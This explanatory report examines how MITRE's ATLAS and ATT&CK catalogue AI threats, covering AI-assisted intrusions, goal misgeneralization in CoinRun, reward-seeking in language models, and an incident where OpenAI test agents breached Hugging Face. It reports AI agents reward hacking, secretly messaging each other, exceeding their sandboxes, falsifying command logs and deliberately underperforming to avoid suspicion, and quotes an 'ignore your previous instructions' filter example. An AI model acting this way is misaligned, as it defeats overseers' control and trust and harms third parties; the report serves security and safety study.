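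This ranking is hard to apply to AI because ATLAS had official cross-references for only 33 of the 333 techniques. The researchers clearly state that they used their own judgement to match the others at the level of tactics. A hospital can learn from the ranking which ordinary intrusion methods are common, but it can learn much less about how often anyone attacks its AI.

Using either catalogue to assess safety can also make a system look safer than it is. Security teams often present their coverage as a heatmap, a copy of the matrix with covered techniques in green and the rest in red. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, questions what "covered" means. A detection rule can have the right label and still miss many of the ways to carry out a technique. It may also lack the data to tell an attack from normal activity.

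Feffer's article comes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), the part of MITRE that runs joint research with companies. CTID's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examines 144 detection rules for Windows security logs and finds that their ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or how good the coverage is. CTID therefore proposes also measuring implementation coverage and detection quality. This is a useful correction, and MITRE deserves credit for having its own staff make it.

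The work is about ATT&CK, but the problem is probably worse in ATLAS, because language offers far more ways to vary an attack than most computer commands do. A company could colour prompt injection green because it has a filter that blocks every message containing the words "ignore your previous instructions", and an attacker could get through by rephrasing the sentence. To find out whether the defence works, the company has to attack it repeatedly in different ways and count how often it fails.

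### Attackers who use AI

AI companies have some of the missing data on frequency, because they can see what attackers ask their models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched what the account holders did with Claude to ATT&CK, which suits attackers who use AI to break into ordinary networks. The 13,873 actions it recorded covered all 14 tactics that ATT&CK version 18 listed for company networks.

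| What account holders used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Impairing defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement (spreading through a network) | 6.5% |

A defender can learn much more from these figures than from a list of techniques, but they cover only people who used Claude and got caught. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts with enough detail for the matching, so the sample may leave out activity that fits ATT&CK badly.

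ATT&CK has no measure of severity either, so Anthropic made its own risk score, from 0 to 100, which adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues wanted to avoid the traditional approach of multiplying such factors, because a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. One of their examples is an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with an AI coding tool, accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The score was designed for tracking attackers, but it had to allow for dangerous cases like this one, where the user has no hostile intent.

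The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also found that the number of techniques an attacker used correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

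The clearest example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the attacker behind a state-sponsored espionage campaign that the company disrupted in November 2025. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many, and several low-risk attackers used more, but GTG-1002 still got the maximum score of 100. Its operators had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to standard hacking tools. Claude Code carried out most of the attack and decided what to do next with only occasional human input. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK had no entry for this kind of orchestration.

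The score is weak evidence for that point. One of its three parts is the model's contribution, so an attacker who leaves most of the work to the model will score highly almost by definition. But ATT&CK still has a gap, because a list of 30 techniques looks the same whether a person or an AI agent chose each step. The difference matters because an attacker who no longer needs skilled people at every step can take on many more targets.

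CISA appeared to take the opposite view in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, a November 30, 2026 alert about tools such as ARTEX, Cairn and HexStrike, which use AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. The tools let attackers work faster, reach more organizations and try more routes into each one, but CISA states that they do not change attackers' "tactics, techniques, and procedures" or the vulnerabilities they target.

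CISA's advice is therefore mostly familiar: take systems off the public internet where possible, install security updates quickly, require logins that resist phishing and limit what each account can do. Several security executives interviewed for *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) agreed that attackers get in the same ways as before. It remains unclear how common the attacks are. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson would not tell the news site The Record how many federal agencies they had affected.

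CISA and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 of their observations to existing ATT&CK categories, as one would expect if CISA is right about techniques. Their complaint is about how attackers combine techniques and who makes the decisions. Orchestration spans all the tactics, so it would fit poorly as one more technique. Guru and colleagues seem to recognize this, since they propose new categories that cut across the matrix.

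CISA goes too far if it means "procedures" in the ATT&CK sense, because handing an intrusion to an AI agent surely changes what the adversary does. Some of CISA's own advice depends on that change, since it tells defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity and to decide in advance who may take emergency measures. Technique labels don't record speed, which determines whether anyone has time to respond.

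Anthropic says it is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could include these behaviours. MITRE added AI-enabled techniques in version 20, two versions after the one Guru and colleagues used, so some of the gap may already have closed. But these additions are techniques, not the cross-cutting categories Guru and colleagues asked for.

ATLAS does slightly better here because its case studies list the steps of an attack in order. But they classify each step by tactic and technique, so a reader has to learn from the description whether a person or an agent chose it and how long it took. The speed of attacks also limits how much any catalogue can help a company under attack. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told Zurier that if the FBI sees the same thing happening at three companies, the fourth should hear about it while there is still time to act. With attacks this fast, a monthly release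 will usually be too late for the fourth company, though it can still help the next one prepare.

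## Can goal misgeneralization be entered in ATLAS?

Most of the gaps described so far are attacks that MITRE could add to ATLAS once somebody documents them. Goal misgeneralization is harder to add, because an AI system can fail in this way with no attacker involved. The best-documented example is an agent that played the video game CoinRun, and a trial case study about it shows where the ATLAS format stops working. Researchers apply the term to rather different failures, so it needs a definition first.

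### What counts as goal misgeneralization

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that learned from a reward R, the intended objective, and then meets a changed environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′, which they call the behavioral objective.

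Goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over, since with too little variety an agent tends to memorize sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy, a goal that matches the intended one in training but separates from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. The outcome therefore depends mostly on which goal is easier for the model to learn.

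*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar point. If two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour in some other situation, a training process that guarantees only good results in training may produce a capable agent with the wrong goal. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

Specification gaming differs from goal misgeneralization because the stated objective is itself wrong. Langosco and colleagues explain that an agent that games its specification scores highly on the reward its developers wrote, while a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of a wrong objective, which it calls goal misspecification. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them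 but no more accurate, because the feedback rewarded the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur in one system, when a developer writes an imperfect objective and the model then generalizes badly from it.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a plain loss of competence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that covers learning systems in general and requires that the model still be capable of achieving the intended goal. In one of its examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and lost points. When they instead flipped the agent's view of the world, it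 got stuck. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization, because the agent was still capable of visiting the spheres in the right order.

Langosco and colleagues also turned this distinction into a calculation. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. In one, the agent is pursuing some goal, and in the other it is a "device" that follows a fixed routine. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over the possibilities:

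p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over possible routines d

A policy misgeneralizes if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, the first probability is higher than the second. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to an agent that reliably walked to where the goal used to be. It gave about 7% to an agent that had memorized a route and got lost when its starting point moved. According to the paper, the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so researchers mostly have to judge from an agent's behavior.

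That judgement can be wrong. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of an agent trained in a small world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. Its policy was a readable decision tree, from which the researchers could tell in advance that it hadn't learned the general task. They confirmed this by moving the goal and the lava. But the agent then got stuck, which Langosco and colleagues would count as a capability failure. Reading the policy did give an early warning, though probably of a different failure from the one in the case study's title.

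### The CoinRun experiment

A CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study with the same arrangement, used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps.

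The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then tested it with the coin moved to a random reachable place. It generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. The reward was correct throughout, because the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in training, going right had earned exactly as much reward as going for the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

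The agent might instead have learned to go to the wall. To test this, the team made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. The training method also produces a critic, which estimates future reward, alongside the actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals. This poses a problem for a case study format that requires an aim for every step, because "the agent's aim" is ambiguous.

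Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more often, and more variation helped further. The researchers also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than that, so it wasn't completely indifferent to coins.

Two percent isn't a general rule, however. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of maze where a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. With standard training, the wrong goal persisted in two of them until about 10% of the levels separated it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough. A developer also has to know what to vary, since the 100,000 levels in the follow-up study varied a great deal but never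 in a way that separated the two goals.

### Newer evidence of failures without an attacker

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how agents come to have one goal rather than another. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned to find one object, and others learned to find one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

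Agents were mostly consistent in how they chose between two unfamiliar objects, although nothing in their training determined how they should choose. Using a single score for each object per agent, Brown and Young could predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second stage had a different target. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

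This experiment measures how goals carry over to new situations, whether or not the result counts as a failure. The mazes are toy environments, but developers also train commercial models in several stages. If the result holds there, an unwanted goal could come from an early stage that was sensible at the time. An investigator who looked for tampered training data would then find none. The training history is a more promising place to look, and Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from it.

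*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies language models instead. Developers train these models partly with a grader, an automated process that scores their answers. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants, just as the coin used to be at the right-hand end of the level.

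The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while in the other's these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

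| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise when it believed that honesty scored well, and usually broke it otherwise. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, although the trend was weak or mixed in some. All these versions come from a capabilities training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

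The same method had a larger effect in models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. For one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

Højmark and colleagues compare reward-seeking with the CoinRun agent, since both involve the right behaviour for the wrong reason. The comparison is fair for training, but the promise test isn't a clean case of goal misgeneralization, because the model believed that the grader rewarded breaking the promise. If that belief had been true, the grader would have been at fault, and the behaviour would have been specification gaming. The experiment measures a disposition that can lead to either failure. The researchers planted the beliefs, which looks a little like an attack, but they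 did so to measure the disposition, which grew between the early and late versions through OpenAI's ordinary training.

The paper also collects cases in which nobody planted anything. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating among the public models METR had tested with the same agent software. Both cases are closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization, since the models were pursuing the score itself.

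### A trial entry for CoinRun

CoinRun is the clearest of these cases, so it is the fairest test. All but one of the general fields in an ATLAS case study are surprisingly easy to fill in for it.

| Field | Trial entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Name | CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Good |
| Description | An agent that always found the coin at the end of a level in training goes to the end when the coin is elsewhere | Good |
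| References | The paper by Langosco and colleagues | Good |
| Type | Exercise | Loose, since researchers arranged the test but nobody played an attacker |
| Actor | Empty | None |
| Target | The CoinRun agent | Good as the name of the system that failed |
| Reporter | Not needed | Only incidents have this field |
| Date | May 2021, when the paper first appeared | Loose, since the agent had acquired its wrong goal in training |

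Langosco and colleagues seem a poor fit for the actor field, although MITRE has entered researchers there many times, even in the GPT-2 case, where nobody broke into anything. Those researchers were demonstrating what an adversary might do to somebody else's system or product, whereas Langosco and colleagues were testing their own agent, which already had the wrong goal before they moved the coin.

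The agent is a more interesting candidate for the adversary because it did pursue something. But an adversary in ATLAS acts deliberately against a system or its owner, and the CoinRun agent couldn't deliberately defy its developers because it had never learned that they cared about the coin. The only remaining candidate is the training process, which has no aims.

The steps are more difficult. Each needs a technique and one of the sixteen tactics.

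| Tactic | Nearest event in CoinRun | Why it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Development | The researchers built the levels and trained the agent | They were trying to make it work |
| AI Model Access | The researchers had full access to the model | It was their own model |
| Persistence | The wrong goal remained after training | Nobody planted it |
| Defense Evasion | Good scores in training concealed the wrong goal | Nobody was hiding anything |
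| AI Attack Staging | The researchers moved the coin | They placed it at random, to see what would happen |
| Impact | The agent missed the coin | Nobody was trying to make it miss |
| The other ten tactics | None | Nothing similar happened |

Several rows come close to fitting goal misgeneralization if one looks only at the events, but the adversary's aim is missing, as it is when an administrator wipes files by accident.

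An analyst could still make the case fit by treating the researchers as the adversary. The entry would have three steps: Full AI Model Access, then Manual Modification of the input, then Erode AI Model Integrity, the technique for degrading a model's performance until people lose confidence in it. Each label has some basis in what happened, but the entry would be misleading. It would make the moved coin look like the cause of the failure and leave out the training levels, where the wrong goal came from. A defender who read it would try to stop people from moving coins, even though moving them more often during training is what helped.

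ATLAS can describe bad training when an adversary causes it. In its case study on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, MITRE records that users coordinated to feed the bot racist and offensive language, and that it then started repeating such language to innocent users. The entry's four steps include poisoning the training data and damaging the model. If Tay had picked up the same language from thousands of users who weren't coordinating or trying to damage it, the bot would have been just as offensive, but the poisoning step would have had no adversary.

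ATLAS's vocabulary for harm fits goal misgeneralization better than the rest of the framework does. Under the tactic Impact, the technique External Harms has sub-techniques for financial, reputational, societal and user harm and for the theft of AI intellectual property. CoinRun harmed nobody, but a hospital's scheduling agent could. Suppose the hospital trains the agent to give the earliest appointments to the most urgent patients, and all the urgent letters in the training data come from the emergency department. The agent may learn to favour that department's letters. If family doctors later start sending urgent cases directly, the agent would still schedule competently, but it would book those patients for next month.

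User Harm and Reputational Harm would describe the results well. MITRE defines reputational harm as a loss of public perception and trust in organizations, and neither that definition nor the one for societal harm includes an attacker. The other definitions would need small edits. The definition of User Harm includes the phrase "victims of the attack", and Financial Harm covers theft, fraud, forgery and pressure to pay the adversary, but not money lost by mistake. The description of the parent technique also begins with adversaries who abuse their access. With these edits, a hospital could record harm from attacks and accidents in the same terms.

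### A weakness that an attacker can trigger

A defender of ATLAS can correctly reply that a wrong goal is a weakness like any other, and that attackers exploit weaknesses. A patient who discovers how the hospital's agent behaves could forge the emergency department's letterhead and jump the queue. In the example with the coloured spheres, an attacker could play the anti-expert and lead the agent where it shouldn't go.

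ATLAS handles such attacks well. If the CoinRun agent were a real robot that collected objects from a warehouse floor, a saboteur who moved the objects would fit the technique Physical Environment Access, under the tactic AI Model Access. Choosing where to put them would be Manual Modification, under AI Attack Staging, and the warehouse's losses would go under Impact. These entries would fill all the fields that were empty for the accident.

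But this entry would describe the saboteur's trick, and its most obvious defences would target the saboteur. Even if the hospital caught every forged letterhead, the agent would still put the family doctors' urgent patients at the back of the queue. Both problems come from the training data, and only retraining the agent or overriding it with a rule would deal with both.

Attackers also exploit only the weaknesses that are useful to them. Nobody gains much from making a game-playing agent miss a coin, so a team that starts by listing who might attack, and why, could reasonably leave that weakness out. But an ordinary change in the environment can expose such a weakness whatever people's motives are, and the family doctors in the example were trying to help their patients.

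The reply does show that looking for attacks can uncover faults that matter even when nobody is attacking. A red team that gets a forged letter to the front of the queue will probably ask why the trick works, and a good answer leads back to the training data. This is a reason to have people or programs try hard to make a system fail.

### The adversary as the worst case

There is a mathematical version of that argument. Let S be a set of situations and L(x) the loss, meaning the harm the system does in situation x. If situation x occurs with probability p(x), the expected loss is Σ p(x)L(x). No single loss can be larger than the largest loss in S. So, provided that every situation which can occur is in S,

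Σ p(x)L(x) ≤ Σ p(x) × max L = max L

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one. The inequality holds for any probabilities, including those produced by bad luck, changing fashions or a new referral policy. A tester can therefore measure the loss in the worst situation in S that an adversary could pick, and use it as an upper limit on the average harm without knowing who or what will determine the situations in practice. If this works, the attacker's viewpoint also covers accidents.

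Suppose an agent always runs right, and coins appear in three kinds of places. The numbers below are invented. The loss is the average number of points the agent misses out of 10. Even in familiar levels it misses one point on average, because it sometimes runs into an enemy.

| Where the coin is | Share of levels in use | True loss | Loss if the tester checks only whether the agent reaches the end |
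|---|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Along the agent's path | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| On a ledge away from the path | 10% | 9 | 1 |
| Expected loss | | 2.4 | 1 |
| Largest loss | | 9 | 1 |

The expected true loss is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.4. An imaginary adversary who can choose among all three kinds of level would pick the ledge, so the upper limit on the expected loss is 9. If ledges became more common, the expected loss would rise, but never above 9. This limit is rather loose, so an owner deciding whether the agent is good enough would also want to know the expected loss.

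Now suppose that S contains only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, as in the original training. However the adversary rearranges the enemies and obstacles, the largest loss it finds is 1. The expected loss in use is 2.4, which exceeds that limit. The inequality is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because some situations that occur in use are not in S.

The limit also fails if the tester includes every level but measures the wrong thing. In the last column, the tester counts only failures to reach the end, and the agent is good at reaching the end wherever the coin is. The largest loss is then 1 again, and adding more levels won't change it.

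Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a refined version of this idea that uses regret, which is the best score any agent could achieve in a level minus the score this agent achieves. An adversary that only looks for low scores may keep choosing impossible levels, such as one where walls completely surround the coin, although they teach the agent nothing. Regret is zero in those levels, because every agent scores zero, and high in a level where the agent runs past an easy coin.

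They proved two results about training, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. The first concerns ordinary training, which aims for a high average score and in practice stops a little short of the best possible one. If the levels that separate the right goal from the wrong one make up a smaller share of training than this shortfall, an agent can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still count as well trained. For instance, if 1% of levels are of this kind, ignoring the cheese lowers the average score by at most 0.01. The second result concerns an agent that keeps its regret close to the minimum even when an adversary chooses the levels. Such an agent must score close to the best possible under any later mixture of those levels, so goal misgeneralization can't occur.

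The experiments mostly supported this. In the maze where cheese is usually in the corner, standard training needed about 10% of levels to have the cheese elsewhere in order to succeed. All the adversarial methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The best adversary could edit levels and had access to the highest possible score in each. It worked in all three mazes as long as there were any useful levels, however rare.

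The methods failed in the two ways one would expect from the small example. When no training levels separated the goals, an adversary that could only reuse or slightly alter existing levels could not prevent goal misgeneralization, but one that could create such levels by editing did. In the maze with keys and chests, the adversary had to estimate the best possible score from experience, and its estimates were poor. One adversarial method did worse there than standard training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also state that they assume a reliable reward in the rare levels, which real developers may not have.

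This is good evidence for adversarial training but weaker evidence for using ATLAS. The adversary in these experiments is a program that selects mazes. It doesn't need an identity, a motive or a way into the system, and it can use anything that can vary in a maze. The techniques in ATLAS come from what attackers and researchers have done on purpose. They would provide the same guarantee only if they also included every situation that arises by accident, such as a change in who sends letters to a hospital. A team can use ATLAS to add hostile situations to S, but it has to find the others another way, for example by asking what could vary in the system's surroundings or by starting from the harm and working backwards.

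Language models make both conditions harder to meet. Nobody can list all the text a model may read, so S is always incomplete. A test may also differ from real use because it is a test. Højmark and colleagues publish transcripts in which models recognize an experiment on reward-seeking and answer accordingly. In one of them, GPT-5.5 treats the conflict between grader and user as a test and submits the code the user would want. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so they don't indicate how common this behavior is. But if a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it, S may be missing the situations that matter most, however hostile the tests are.

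The loss is a problem too, because developers often measure it with a grader. A reward-seeking model that predicts the grader correctly will get a high score in every situation the adversary can find. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that more varied training situations, which worked for CoinRun, may not be enough to remove reward-seeking.

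## When an AI agent breaks into a company undirected, who is the adversary?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. This was much harder to distinguish from an attack than the CoinRun agent running past a coin in a video game. US agencies now call such an event a control incident. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, and it took a week after the break-in ended to work out that its own models were responsible.

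### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, the flag. According to OpenAI's postmortem, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to see the models' full abilities.

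Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them shared an improvised message board inside an internal OpenAI service, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

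OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal OpenAI service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message board activity and some forbidden internet access |
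| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face locks them out |
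| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on July 16 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack, not realizing that OpenAI itself was the source. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realized that both companies were investigating the same incident.

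### Two descriptions of the same events

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that AI agents had carried out the intrusion but not whose agents they were. OpenAI wrote its postmortem in August with access to the agents' messages and written reasoning. Both accounts seem broadly accurate, but they have surprisingly little in common.

| | Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI, August 26 |
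|---|---|---|
| What happened | An intrusion into production systems | A test in which models went far beyond their task |
| Who or what acted | An unknown attacker's AI agents | OpenAI's own models, with no person directing them |
| Apparent aim | Access, credentials and data | A passing score |
| Main evidence | A log of more than 17,000 events | Agents' messages, actions and written reasoning |
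| Main repairs | Close the way in, revoke credentials, rebuild machines | Isolate and monitor tests better, change how models learn |

Anyone who knows ATT&CK could label the stages from Hugging Face's account alone. Hugging Face describes Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Lateral Movement and Command and Control, some of them in nearly those words. CoinRun fitted no tactic, but the OpenAI agents were pursuing the aims these tactics name. A tactic covers only one stage, so an agent that collects passwords to pass a test fits Credential Access as well as a spy does.

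This fit had practical value. Elastic, a company that sells security software, matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers could already switch on. Hugging Face's detection system had flagged the compromise by connecting several suspicious signals. Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. It didn't need to know why the agents were there to do any of this.

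The description was less useful for identifying what was behind the attack. Hugging Face suggested that the agents might be driven by either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an openly available model without restrictions. Both guesses imply that someone had chosen to attack. Neither allowed for a safety-minded company's own test, which would have been an odd thing to suspect. Hugging Face also rightly reported the break-in to the police.

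Knowing the aim might also have helped Hugging Face predict the agents' next moves. A thief would probably look for customer data or something to sell. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were looking mainly for clues about how ExploitGym would score them, which made records of other AI tests an attractive target. When the agents found little of use, at least one of the leading ones seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face.

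OpenAI has explained why the agents were looking for such clues. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent days looking for a way to fool this second check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

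The agents' difficulties with the tasks point to a fix that no one could have identified from Hugging Face's logs. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concludes that agents need a safe way to give up, and it is training models to report a broken task or stop instead of trying increasingly questionable methods.

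After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold, without any change to the model itself. However, the result comes from OpenAI's own test, and the company already knew what behaviour it was looking for.

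At least 96 agents falsified parts of the record of their own commands, always in small trials. To an investigator who saw only the altered records, this would look like an intruder hiding from security staff, which ATT&CK would put under Stealth. But Wijk and colleagues found from the agents' reasoning that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and saw no case of an agent reasoning about fooling people. The records are unreliable whatever the motive, but to prevent a repeat, a company has to examine how it scores its models as well as who can edit its logs.

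### Specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or poor containment?

OpenAI's main explanation is specification gaming, which it calls reward hacking. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found growing numbers of agents searching for hidden files and evaluation code or testing the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks that may have encouraged similar conduct in the July tests.

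The investigators disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. This second account better explains why agents that had the right flag kept going. It is based on about 1,300 transcripts, too many for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that Sol had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it lied to them, but found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

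On either account, this was an unusual kind of specification gaming. An agent normally exploits a weakness in the objective its developers wrote. The real scorer here was easy to cheat, but the agents were trying to satisfy a stricter one that they had wrongly inferred from a published paper. This looks more like the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured, except that nobody had planted the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

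Goal misgeneralization may explain the message board. OpenAI trains some models to work in groups, with a tool for messaging each other. It believes that agents without this tool began leaving notes for one another through "generalization from multi-agent training". If so, a habit that was useful in one setting carried over to another where OpenAI didn't want it, much as running right did in CoinRun. But goal misgeneralization requires a correct training signal, and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run in which it could have helped agents score well. If it did help, training was rewarding the wrong behaviour directly. Nobody has published enough about the training to settle this. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate it because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

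Others emphasize OpenAI's precautions. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, blames governance in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from IANS, a firm that advises security teams, points to the warning signs that OpenAI missed.

OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. It admits that its monitors of agents' written reasoning, which covered much of its training, did not run on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be true, but the June 27 alert raises doubt about how much this would have helped. A tool raised the alarm then and people traced it to ExploitGym, but the run still continued. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts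 unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This change seems at least as important as the better monitors.

Poor containment and a badly trained model are compatible explanations. Poor containment explains why the agents' behaviour reached another company, and bad training explains why they behaved that way at all. Tests in which the agents had nothing to escape from can help show how much of the behaviour came from training.

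### Tests with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, with some of the developers' safeguards turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

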